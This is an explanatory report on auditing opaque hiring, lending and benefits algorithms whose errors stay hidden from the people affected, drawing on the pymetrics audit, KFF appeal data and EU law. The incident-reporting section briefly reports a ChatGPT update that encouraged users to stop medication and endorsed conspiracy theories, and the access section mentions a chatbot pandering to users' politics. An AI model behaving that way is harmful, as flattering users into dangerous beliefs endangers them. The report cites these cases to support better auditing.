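# Auditing opaque decision systems whose errors are hidden from the people they affect

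## Why the people affected cannot see these errors

Employers, lenders, insurers and public agencies use software to score, rank or filter people. Auditors measure how these systems behave, usually to find out how often they make mistakes and whether they treat some groups worse than others. Many of the systems run on an opaque model, which auditors cannot inspect because its owner keeps it secret, it is too complex to read, or both. The people being scored, ranked or filtered often know even less than the auditor, and some never learn that a decision took place. Decisions and consequences that the affected person cannot see are called hidden outcomes. Few people complain about them, so auditors have to find the errors some other way.

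Hiring is a well-documented example. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million job applications that the software vendor pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Each applicant played 12 or 16 online games. A model compared the applicant's play with that of at least 50 people already in the role and gave a score between 0 and 1. Employers received a "do not recommend" for applications that scored below 0.5, which were 41.8% of applications on average. A hiring manager was unlikely to consider these applications further.

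A rejected applicant gets a refusal or hears nothing. She does not know her score, which parts of her gameplay lowered it, or how the model scored the other 2,400 or so applicants for a typical position. She cannot know whether she would have done the job well, because she was not hired. The result may also affect her later applications, because the vendor kept game results for 330 days and reused them. Since 42 of its models screened applicants for more than one company, a rejection by one of those models at one employer meant a rejection at the next employer that used it.

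### Five hidden things

Sometimes people do not know that a decision was made about them. A person has no reason to suspect that a job advert exists if an advertising system never shows it to them, or that a risk score exists if nobody discloses it. The plaintiffs in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* allege that a hiring-software company scored them without their knowledge. The company rejects the allegations, but according to Fortune (2026), nobody disputes that it rates candidates from zero to five. Even litigants can disagree about whether a decision happened. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the vendor argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the people suing it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

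In other cases the person sees the decision but not the reason. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes Kyle Behm, who knew that firms kept rejecting him. He learned only later that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which seemingly detected his mental health condition and marked him down for it.

Applicants also cannot see how others were treated, and detecting discrimination requires that comparison. Auditors compare selection rates, the share of each group that receives the favourable decision. Across all pymetrics applications, the rate was 58.3% for White applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants. The ratio of the second rate to the first, called the impact ratio, is 0.90, and US regulators may investigate when it falls below 0.8. However, US guidelines apply the test to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues did this, they found adverse impact against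 Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions that had enough data to test. A rejected applicant could not have made either comparison, and someone with only the overall totals would have missed the adverse impact in individual positions.

The people affected also cannot see what would have happened had the decision gone the other way, and neither can the operator. A bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan, nor does a judge find out whether a defendant detained before trial would have come to court.

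Affected people do know their own group membership, which auditors often do not. Race was missing for 59.8% of the pymetrics applicants and gender for 52.0%, partly because each employer decided whether the vendor could collect such data. Without this data, an auditor who has a record of every decision still cannot tell how each group fared.

### Notation, and the cells that stay empty

A few symbols make these gaps exact:

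- *x* is the input: everything the system uses about a person, such as game results or a credit history.
- *f* is the model, and *f(x)* its output for that person, often a score.
- *D* is the decision, with *D* = 1 for the favourable one and *D* = 0 for the unfavourable one.
- *Y* is the true outcome that the decision is supposed to anticipate, with *Y* = 1 if the person would do the job well or repay the loan.
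- *A* is the person's group, such as race or sex.

In the pymetrics data, the score *f(x)* alone determines the decision *D*, with *D* = 1 when *f(x)* is above 0.5. Elsewhere, a caseworker or judge sees *f(x)* and then decides, so *D* may not follow the score.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard device of potential outcomes to describe the true outcome. Each person has an outcome *Y*(1) that would follow one decision and an outcome *Y*(0) that would follow the other, but the data contain only the outcome of the decision actually made. For hiring and lending, the outcome of interest is *Y*(1), what the person would do if given the chance. From here on, *Y* means *Y*(1).

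At the average pymetrics rates, the model would recommend 582 of 1,000 applications and reject 418. In this hypothetical example, the employer hires all 582, and 466 of them do well.

| | *Y* = 1 (would do well) | *Y* = 0 (would do badly) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *D* = 1 (selected) | 466, observed | 116, observed | 582 |
| *D* = 0 (rejected) | empty: wrongly rejected | empty: rightly rejected | 418 |

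The employer can calculate that 80% of its hires succeeded, but not how many good applicants it rejected. The system could have wrongly rejected anywhere from 0 to 418 people, or 0% to 47% of all good applicants (at most 418 out of 884). Statisticians call this selective labels, meaning that the data contain true outcomes only for people who received one of the two decisions.

In real hiring, the upper row also has gaps, because employers turn down some of the people the software recommends. In other systems, the empty row may not be the row of refusals. If a benefits agency investigates only the claims that its software flags as suspicious, the row of unflagged claims is empty, because the agency never learns the truth about them. To compare groups, an auditor needs a separate table for each value of *A*, and cannot make these tables where *A* is missing.

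### Why complaints, appeals and incident reports undercount

Complaints cannot reliably fill in the lower row, because wrongly and rightly rejected people leave the same record, with *D* = 0 and *Y* blank. An employer can identify bad hires from its own files, but not the good applicants it rejected, so it may adjust the system to reduce the first kind of error while making the second worse.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) starts from the difficulty that someone who suffers a harm cannot tell whether it is an isolated incident or part of a pattern. The pymetrics applicants submitted 1.24 applications each on average, so most had only one decision to go on. Suppose an applicant thinks it equally likely that the system rejects 42% of everybody or that it rejects 52% of her group. One rejection raises her belief in the second possibility from 50%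 to about 55% (0.52 / (0.52 + 0.42) = 0.55), which is hardly grounds for a complaint. By contrast, an auditor with about 390 decisions from each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap at the usual 5% significance level.

Appeals fall short even when people can see the decision and have a right to contest it. Insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the US health programme for older people, require advance approval for many treatments, and some use AI to review the requests. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the US health-policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers refused 4.1 million requests in whole or in part in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of those they reviewed on appeal.

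Reversals therefore came to about 9% of all refusals (0.115 × 0.807). Nobody tested the 88.5% that were not appealed. The share of all refusals open to reversal is between 9%, if every one of those would have been upheld, and 98%, if every one would have been overturned. These figures are bounds, the lowest and highest values that fit the data and the stated assumptions. People who appeal are probably not typical of people who are refused, so the 80.7% reversal rate cannot safely be applied to everyone. Not every reversal is proof of a mistake either, since, as KFF points out, the original request may have lacked a required document.

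Reversal rates also depend on who reviews the insurers' own decisions. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports rates for 2025 of 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) and 43% on the federal insurance marketplace. In Medicare Advantage, an independent body automatically reviews any refusal that an insurer upholds, and the US health department's inspector general has suggested that this may make insurers look harder at their own decisions. The higher rate therefore need not mean that they make more mistakes. The published data are also limited because insurers had to report percentages but not counts, so a reversal rate of 0% can mean that every appeal failed or that there were no appeals.

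Incident databases mostly collect news events, as Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, and a failure that affects only a small share of users seldom becomes news. They contrast this with the ChatGPT update of April 2025, which encouraged some users to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. OpenAI withdrew it about a week after complaints began to spread online. Everyone could see those outputs and easily post them, but when a score goes only to an employer, the person scored can do neither. Dai and colleagues knew of no public system in mainstream use that gathers individual reports about an AI system and analyses them together.

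People who do notice an error may still keep it to themselves. *Seeing Like an Algorithmic Error* (Ananny, 2022) argues that turning a glitch that one person experiences into a public problem takes deliberate work, and that without it the glitch remains a quirk for the company to fix privately, on its own timetable. Even errors that cause serious harm may not be corrected quickly. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment-benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him (Raji, Kumar et al., 2022, *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*).

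None of this makes reports worthless. Dai and colleagues work out when they can reveal a disparity even though most errors go unreported. Their key quantity is the report-to-incidence ratio, ρ: the probability that a person files a report divided by the probability that a person suffers the harm. Write ρₐ for the same ratio within group *a*. Bayes' rule then gives

relative risk of group *a* = (group's share of reports ÷ group's share of population) × (ρ ÷ ρₐ)

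where relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Suppose a group files 1.75 times as many reports as its size would predict, and its report-to-incidence ratio is at most 1.25 times the average. Its relative risk is then at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4, or 40% more harm than average. On vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, a test built on this reasoning picked out groups already known to fare worse, using only a fraction of the data that had first revealed the problem.

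When outcomes are hidden, the problem is ρₐ, the relative reporting rate. If a group suffers 1.4 times the average harm but is half as likely as others to notice and report it, its share of reports will be 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7 times its share of the population, and it will look safer than average in the database. Reports can therefore support a finding of harm if we assume a limit on how much a group over-reports, but a lack of reports is very little evidence that a group is safe.

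### Three meanings of "proxy"

Complaints will not supply the missing facts, so auditors estimate them. Much of the literature describes this work with the word "proxy", which has three meanings that are easy to confuse.

A surrogate is a model that the auditor builds to imitate the audited system. To study a secret screening model, for example, an auditor might collect many pairs of *x* and *D*, train a new model to predict *D* from *x*, and examine the new model. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match those of the original. If fidelity is poor, the findings describe the surrogate rather than the original.

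An imputation model estimates a missing fact about people, such as *A* from a surname and address, or *Y* for applicants whom a lender refused. It does not imitate the audited system, and its mistakes put people in the wrong cell of the table. "Proxy model" covers both surrogates and imputation models, because the auditor builds both.

A proxy variable, by contrast, is an input already in the system that correlates with a protected attribute, as a postcode often does with race. A model can use it to treat groups differently without receiving *A*. Such variables are not always obvious. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact in a system that scored people on games with no overt demographic content, even though its maker tried to remove bias from each model. The same postcode that lets a lender's model disadvantage a group may also be what the auditor's imputation model uses to identify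 that group.

"Proxy" is also used more loosely for a measurable target that replaces the one an institution cares about. Liu and colleagues give the example of healthcare systems that predict patients' future costs as a "proxy" for their medical need. Costs are convenient because billing records contain them, but a model can predict costs accurately and still misidentify who is ill. In the notation above, this is a problem with the choice of *Y*.

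The methods divide up according to which missing fact they try to recover:

| What is hidden | Method that tries to recover it |
|---|---|
| The decision itself | Experiments on the live service, using accounts or applications that the auditor controls |
| The reason | Paired tests, which change one input and compare the two decisions, or a surrogate that the auditor can inspect |
| The treatment of others | Analysis of decision records, comparing selection rates between groups |
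| The result had the decision gone the other way | Imputation models for *Y*, and bounds |
| Group membership | Imputation models for *A* |

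## Choosing the question and the access it requires

A complaint such as "this lender is unfair to people from my part of town" is too vague to test. It could mean that the lender marks people down for their address, that it refuses them more often than other applicants, that it refuses good borrowers from that area more often than good borrowers from elsewhere, or that it has the wrong idea of a good borrower. A lender can do one of these without doing another. Auditors therefore start by choosing a target quantity, the number they will try to estimate.

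MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* advises auditors to start with the people who might be harmed by a particular use of a system, and then to work out how to monitor for that harm. An auditor concerned about a lender refusing people who would have repaid needs the rate of wrongful refusals, while one concerned about loans that may leave people in debt needs the rate of wrongful approvals. Both also have to decide whether to count only applicants or to include people who never applied, because a lender that treats all its applicants alike may have advertised to only one group.

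### Four target quantities for one lender

Suppose a lender decides on 1,000 applicants from group *a* and 1,000 from group *b*. Its model uses income, credit history and postcode, but not group membership. The lender trained the model to predict *T*, which is 1 if a borrower would get through the first year without a late payment and 0 otherwise. The auditor cares about a different outcome, *Y*, which is whether the borrower would repay in full. Suppose also, unrealistically, that the auditor knows *T* and *Y* even for the people the lender refused.

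| | Group *a* | Group *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay on time and repay in full | 800 (720 approved) | 500 (450 approved) |
| Would pay late but repay in full | 40 (8 approved) | 200 (40 approved) |
| Would pay late and never repay in full | 160 (32 approved) | 300 (60 approved) |
| All applicants | 1,000 (760 approved) | 1,000 (550 approved) |

The first target quantity is the effect of changing one attribute while leaving the rest of the application alone:

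effect = average of [*D* with the new value − *D* with the old value]

Changing an applicant's group has exactly zero effect here because the model never receives it, but changing the postcode may have a large effect. If the auditor gives group *b*'s applicants postcodes from areas where group *a* lives, and approvals rise from 550 to 640, the effect of postcode is 9 percentage points. Opposite changes cancel out in an average, so it helps to count the changed decisions too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes a stricter, worst-case version, in which the difference between any two applicants' outputs may not exceed a fixed multiple of the difference between the applicants themselves. This version requires someone to decide how to measure the difference between two applicants.

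The gap in selection rates compares the groups as they are, with all their differences in income and credit history:

gap = P(*D* = 1 | *A* = *a*) − P(*D* = 1 | *A* = *b*) = 0.76 − 0.55 = 0.21

The impact ratio is 0.55 / 0.76 = 0.72, below the 0.8 threshold for employers. So the lender fails a test on selection rates even though it passes one on group membership.

For the gap in error rates, the auditor looks only at people who deserved the same decision. Measured against the lender's own label, the gap in wrongful refusals is

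gap = P(*D* = 0 | *T* = 1, *A* = *b*) − P(*D* = 0 | *T* = 1, *A* = *a*) = 50/500 − 80/800 = 0

The lender also approves 20% of the late payers in each group, so it passes again. These equal error rates produce the unequal selection rates. A group's selection rate is 0.9 times its share of on-time payers plus 0.2 times its share of late payers, so the groups' rates differ by (0.9 − 0.2) × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.21. When groups differ in *T*, a model that does better than chance cannot equalise both error rates and selection rates.

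All of this takes *T* for granted. To find out whether the model predicts the right thing at all, the auditor asks what share of the people whom the label counts as bad borrowers would in fact repay in full:

gap = P(*Y* = 1 | *T* = 0, *A* = *b*) − P(*Y* = 1 | *T* = 0, *A* = *a*) = 200/500 − 40/200 = 0.20

Perhaps more people in group *b* have irregular incomes, and pay late but in full. The lender wrongly refuses 210 of 700 good borrowers in group *b* (30%) and 112 of 840 in group *a* (13%) when measured against *Y*. These same decisions passed the earlier error-rate test, so an auditor who accepts the operator's label can certify a system that refuses good borrowers in one group more than twice as often as in the other.

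The choice of measure depends partly on which data are reliable. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models. For a model that predicted reoffending, they used selection rates, because racial bias in policing affects the re-arrest records they would otherwise have used as the true outcome. For a model that predicted who had public health insurance, they averaged the gaps in false and true positive rates, because a person wrongly predicted to be insured could miss out on help.

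### What each kind of access supports

The four quantities require different facts. For instance, nobody can calculate a selection rate from a model's source code alone, because the code does not show who applied.

| Access | Effect of one attribute | Gap in selection rates | Gap in error rates | Whether the target is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Yes | With a realistic sample of applicants and their groups | If the sample also has outcomes | Only by comparing scores with outcomes from elsewhere |
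| Scraped or donated data | Rarely | For the people in the data | Rarely, as outcomes are usually missing | Rarely |
| Decision records | Only with strong assumptions | Yes, if they include group | For people whose outcomes are known | If they include both *T* and *Y* |
| Training data and documents | No | No | No | They reveal *T*, but not how far it departs from *Y* |
| Model internals | Yes | Same data needed as for queries | Same data needed as for queries | Same data needed as for queries |

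Query access, often called black-box access, lets an auditor only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. It suits the first quantity best, because the auditor controls which inputs change. To measure the others, she must supply the population herself. According to Zaccour and colleagues, Lum and Isaac audited the predictive-policing system PredPol in 2016 by querying it with police records and a synthetic population. Queries with invented applicants show how a model would treat those applicants, but the resulting selection rates are only as realistic as the applicants.

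Some auditors collect outputs without the operator's help. Consumer Reports, in *New Paper: Opening Black Boxes*, distinguishes scraping, in which a program gathers what a service displays, from crowdsourced audits, in which volunteers donate records of their own dealings with the service. Both capture real behaviour, but volunteers choose themselves. If refused borrowers are more willing to donate than approved ones, the measured selection rate will be too low. If that difference in willingness varies by group, the measured gap between groups will also be wrong. Crowdsourced audits also miss people who do not know that a system scored them, since they have nothing to donate. In the United States, scraping carries legal risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and under services' terms of use.

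Decision records are the natural source for selection and error rates, and totals alone can be enough. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated the tax authority's model for detecting childcare-benefit fraud. The institute could not query the model and had only confusion matrices, which count correct and incorrect decisions for each group. Its comparison of the groups still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. Records are less useful for isolating the effect of one attribute, such as postcode, because applicants with different postcodes also differ in other ways.

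Training data and documents show what the developers designed the model to do. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes when ranking posts. The company's data scientists later found that posts attracting the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had read the ranking objective could have questioned this weighting early. But the same data and training procedure can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness, so an auditor cannot learn from documents how the finished model treats people.

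White-box access lets an auditor inspect a model's internals, including its learned weights and the intermediate values it computes for each input. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the benefit with a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot can collect only examples of pandering or its absence. With access to the internals, she can train a classifier to predict from them whether a user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, she has stronger evidence that the chatbot does not treat the two groups differently, although such methods are still imperfect. The same technique could test whether the lender's model infers applicants' group membership from their postcodes and credit histories, but not whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

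### Whether query access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone cannot support a rigorous audit, for five reasons. A system has far too many possible inputs to try, so auditors miss rare failures. They cannot examine components separately, such as a filter placed after the model. The results depend on which inputs the auditor thought of, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on those cases. Explanations built from queries often misidentify what caused a decision. Queries also do little to help fix the problems they uncover. The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data and details of deployment. To protect trade secrets, auditors could work in secure rooms or run their analyses remotely while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

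Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for companies and regulators, rejected all five points in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She uses all the historical data she can get, rather than invented inputs, to see how the system treated actual people. She thinks engineers should locate and repair the faulty component, and that an auditor paid to fix problems would have a conflict of interest. She considers most explanations of algorithms nonsense, and a system's underlying reasoning does not matter to her if it consistently passes a well-designed battery of discrimination tests.

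Part of this disagreement is about what "black box" means. Casper and colleagues mean an auditor who can only send queries, whereas O'Neil obtains real decision records, sometimes because a regulator insists on them. Her argument is persuasive for selection rates, which can be measured without access to the system's internals. It also works for error rates where the records contain true outcomes, but the hypothetical lender would pass a consistent series of tests based on *T*. Historical records also don't resolve the point about rare failures, since they contain only inputs the system has already received. That matters more for a chatbot that anyone can prompt with anything than for a credit model with a few dozen numerical inputs.

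Cen and Alur treat query access as the minimum. Queries produce evidence about the particular model in use, expose no code or data, and still work when the operator rebuilds the model with the same kinds of input and output. How much more an auditor needs depends on what she has to prove, and for this they frame the audit as a hypothesis test. They write a requirement as a function *g*(*f*) that is 0 or less when the system complies. If the law allowed a gap in selection rates of at most *η*, the function would be

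*g*(*f*) = |gap| − *η*

and the auditor would choose between two hypotheses:

*H*₀: *g*(*f*) ≤ 0 (the system complies)
*H*₁: *g*(*f*) > 0 (it does not)

The auditor keeps *H*₀ unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it, so the choice of *H*₀ determines who bears the burden of proof. Suppose *η* is 5 points and the lender releases only 20 decisions from each group, with 15 approvals in group *a* and 11 in group *b*. The gap is 20 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −9 to 49. The lender passes if the law presumes compliance, but fails on the same evidence if the law presumes noncompliance, because it has not shown that the gap is small. With the full 1,000 decisions from each group, the interval is about 17 to 25 points, and the lender fails under either presumption.

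Under a presumption of compliance, operators thus benefit from handing over as little as possible. Cen and Alur see this weakness in New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring software, whose rules call for "statistically significant" audits without specifying the presumption. Their framework helps less with the fourth quantity, because it can test any requirement written as *g* but cannot show that the requirement used the wrong outcome.

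### How poor data distort an audit

Even a cooperative operator may remove names, columns or whole records to protect privacy. Zaccour and colleagues measured what this does to an audit. They used records of about 25,800 people released on parole in Georgia and about 221,700 low-income residents of New York State. Acting as the operator, they trained a model on 70% of each dataset. They audited it on the remaining 30% to get a baseline, then damaged the audit data in various ways and checked whether the result changed. They repeated this over 100 random splits.

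Small samples sometimes made the wrong group appear disadvantaged. In one case, the model labelled Black parolees as future reoffenders more often than White parolees, by 7 percentage points. Yet White parolees appeared to be the disadvantaged group in over 10% of samples of 1,000 records and 25% of samples of 500.

Missing inputs distorted the audit's estimates when the auditor had to query the model with incomplete records. On the parole data, removing five to seven of the least important inputs made the estimates unreliable. On the insurance data, removing only two or three did. Where the true disparity was large, the missing inputs pulled the estimate towards zero. An auditor may never notice, because she often does not know which inputs the model expects.

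Missing values distorted the estimates even more when they affected only the disadvantaged group. When the researchers deleted 1% of that group's values for the model's five most important inputs, only 72% of the estimates fell within the baseline's 95% confidence interval. The figure was 25% for auditors who had to build their own copy of the model. The researchers also tested synthetic data, which are artificial records generated to resemble real ones. Every generator they tried understated disparities, and one called PrivBayes produced data that suggested equal treatment regardless of the actual disparity.

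Totals with added noise did much better. Differential privacy hides each individual by adding random noise to published figures, and a smaller value of its parameter *ε* means more noise and more privacy. In these experiments the noise moved each count in a confusion matrix by an average of 1/*ε* people, or 2 people at *ε* = 0.5 and 20 at *ε* = 0.05. With more than 5,000 records, estimates were reliable even at *ε* = 0.05, but with 1,000 records auditors needed an *ε* of about 0.5. Zaccour and colleagues conclude that operators could routinely publish noisy confusion matrices, but that auditors still need individual records to find out why a disparity exists.

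In a plain-language summary of *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), Zaccour, Binns and Rocher advise taking a worrying disparity seriously even when the data are imperfect, since incomplete data tend to understate the problem. But in their own experiments, when the model treated both groups equally and values were missing only for the disadvantaged group, the audit produced a false disparity. An auditor should therefore compare the rates of missing data between groups before relying on this rule. Every record in the simulations also included the person's race and the true outcome, while audits of hidden outcomes often lack both.

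### Legal routes to the data

European law offers three routes to access, none of which gives an outside auditor a lender's full decision records. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives the most access. It lets vetted researchers from universities or civil society request data from very large online platforms and search engines. Zaccour and colleagues report that this data can include performance figures, training data and source code, and that a company must justify any restriction. A researcher could use Article 40 to study who sees job adverts on a large social network, but not to audit a bank or a benefits agency. For public bodies, she may have to rely on freedom-of-information laws, but Zaccour and colleagues found that agencies rarely share details of their algorithms under these laws.

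The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives individuals a right to see data about themselves. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided how far this right extends to automated decisions. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet Austria later sent her a score showing very good credit standing. The CJEU's judgment records the Austrian court's view that this information contradicted the profiling that had led to the refusal.

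The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Telling her how much different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but a mathematical formula would not. That change is the first target quantity, calculated for one person. A company that claims trade secrets must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides what she may see.

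She still has no other scores to compare with hers. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed giving her a list of scores from the six months before and after her own so that she could check the company's account. Under the ruling, if the company objects to releasing other people's data, the data go to the regulator or court. Auditors can ask many volunteers to request their own records and pool the results, although the volunteers will be self-selected, as with any donated data.

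Companies have since gained some grounds for refusal. In March 2026, in a case about an optician's newsletter, the court ruled that a request made solely to claim compensation afterwards may be abusive (CJEU, *A request for access to one's own personal data*, 2026). The law firm Heuking notes in *ECJ* (2026) that even a person's first request can be abusive, but that the company has to prove it. Volunteers in an audit have a different purpose, which organisers would be wise to record. A pending European Commission proposal could matter more. According to the digital-rights network EDRi (2026), which opposes it, the proposal would let companies refuse, delay or charge for requests they consider abusive or excessive. It was before the Council and Parliament in mid-July, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026).

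The third route, the EU AI Act, cannot yet be used for most of the systems discussed here. The Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness and screening job applicants as high-risk uses, and providers of such systems will have to document and assess them. Those duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for these uses and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the burden on companies partly to late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight.

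The same amendment makes it easier to audit for bias by widening the legal basis for processing sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct it. This legal basis previously covered only providers of high-risk systems. It now also covers organisations that use those systems, and providers and users of other AI, where the processing is strictly necessary and subject to safeguards. A bank could rely on it to compare error rates by ethnic group, but it does not oblige the bank to share the data with an outside auditor.

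## Analysing records of real decisions

Pymetrics gave its records to Bommasani and colleagues under a contract, not through any of these legal routes. The contract let the company remove confidential information before publication but not edit or block the findings. The records cover 3,372,132 people and 1,746 positions. Each application's entry lists the position, employer, model, score and recommendation, along with the applicant's race and gender if she reported them.

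### Deciding what to count

The auditor first chooses the unit of analysis, the set of decisions over which she calculates each rate. It could be all the decisions made by a vendor's software, all those made by one employer, or those on applications for a single job. US guidelines on employee selection apply job by job, so Bommasani and colleagues calculated rates for each job. Rates for each model would also be useful, since a vendor can retrain a faulty model. Pymetrics had 555 models for its 1,746 positions, so some models served several jobs.

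The auditor also has to define a favourable decision. The study counted any score above 0.5 as favourable, following the vendor's practice, but some employers saw red, yellow and green labels or five tiers instead of a yes or no. If an employer interviewed only people in the top tier, its cut-off was higher than 0.5, and the gap between groups at that cut-off may have differed from the gap at 0.5.

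Records also need cleaning. Bommasani and colleagues removed models that had never assessed a real applicant, applications without a score, and near-identical duplicates. They also corrected cases in which several employers shared one identification number.

### Selection rates, overall and job by job

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. The 0.8 threshold comes from the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). Across all pymetrics applications, the ratios for Black (0.90), Asian (0.91) and Hispanic (0.97) applicants all pass. The company's own researchers had earlier found no cause for concern in the overall rates.

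However, the overall ratio can be high when the ratios for individual jobs are low. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a warehouse job, and another 1,000 from each apply for a finance job:

| | Group *a* selected | Group *b* selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance job | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 0.71 |
| Warehouse job | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 0.71 |
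| Both jobs | 1,200 of 2,000 (60%) | 1,200 of 2,000 (60%) | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, but the two combined pass with a perfect score. Someone from group *a* who wanted to work in finance gains nothing from her group's success in the warehouse. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) quotes Sarah Bana, a co-author of the study, who gives almost the same example and says she and her colleagues found roughly this pattern.

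Pooling jobs can also produce a disparity that exists in no single job. Suppose the screening software accepts 70% of applicants from each group for one job and 40% for another. Group *a* sends 800 applications to the first job and 200 to the second, and group *b* sends 200 to the first and 800 to the second. The overall selection rates are 64% for group *a* and 46% for group *b*, a ratio of 0.72, although both groups have the same selection rate within each job. The auditor may still want to know why the groups apply for different jobs, but she should not report that the software caused the gap.

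Bommasani and colleagues point out that a sample calculation in the official guidance on New York City's Local Law 144 appears to merge a vendor's data from several employers. An auditor who followed this example could miss the disparities in both jobs in the table.

The four-fifths rule is losing official support. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, sent the White House a proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the rule, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. It voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind them, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Employers can still be liable for practices with unequal effects because that liability comes from statute, as National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026)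 explains. Other agencies may continue to apply the guidelines.

### Telling a disparity from chance

Small groups can have very different selection rates by luck. The usual check is the pooled two-sample *z*-test, which divides the gap by the amount of variation that chance would typically produce:

*z* = (*s*₂ − *s*₁) / √[ *p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) ]

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups combined:

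*p* = (*s*₁*n*₁ + *s*₂*n*₂) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

A *z* of 1.96 or more is significant at the usual 5% level. For the finance job, *p* is 0.6, the bottom of the fraction is √(0.6 × 0.4 × 0.002) = 0.022, and *z* is 0.20 / 0.022, or about 9. If only 30 people from each group had applied, and the software had selected 15 from group *a* and 21 from group *b*, the impact ratio would still be 0.71, but *z* would be only 1.6. A gap of this size needs about 47 applicants per group to be significant. With very small groups the *z*-test becomes unreliable, and an exact method such as Fisher's test is safer.

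In very large groups, by contrast, even a small gap can be statistically significant. The pymetrics data contain roughly 155,000 applications from Black applicants and 640,000 from White applicants, so the overall gap of 5.8 percentage points has a *z* of about 41. Chance cannot explain the gap, but the ratio is 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues followed EEOC guidance and recorded adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and *z* was at least 1.96.

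### Correcting for hundreds of tests

The researchers limited their results to positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, which left 772 positions to test for adverse impact against Black applicants. Even if Black applicants were treated the same as a fixed comparison group in every position, *z* would exceed 1.96 to their disadvantage by chance in about 2.5% of positions, or about 19. The auditor also uses whichever group did best as the comparison group. With four groups of equal size, this raises the chance of a false alarm for any one group from 2.5% to about 6%.

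The study used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, in this case to 5%. It works with *p*-values. A *p*-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the groups' true rates were equal. The auditor ranks the *p*-values of her *m* tests from smallest to largest. She then finds the highest rank *k* at which

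*p*-value ≤ (*k* / *m*) × 0.05

and accepts that result and every one ranked above it.

Suppose she tests ten positions. The six smallest *p*-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.030 and 0.040, and the other four are all above 0.05. Without a correction, six are significant. The corrected limits for the first six ranks are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020, 0.025 and 0.030. The fourth *p*-value is the largest one within its limit, so she reports four positions.

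Of the 772 positions, 136 (17.6%) showed adverse impact against Black applicants before the correction and 82 (10.6%) afterwards. The higher figure counts the positions that would fail if someone tested each one alone. Bommasani and colleagues suggest it may matter just as much for enforcement, since the EEOC can investigate individual employers. That is reasonable if an investigator already has a particular job in mind, but an investigator who picks a job from the 772 results would need the correction. The lower figure is the safer estimate of how common the problem was among the vendor's clients. Both percentages leave out the 974 positions the researchers could not test.

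The study also reports an average impact ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants, lower than the 0.90 calculated from overall selection rates. The 0.84 is an average across positions, and the ratio for each position compares a group's selection rate with that of the group selected at the highest rate for that position. Even White applicants, who had the highest selection rate overall, average 0.96 on this measure.

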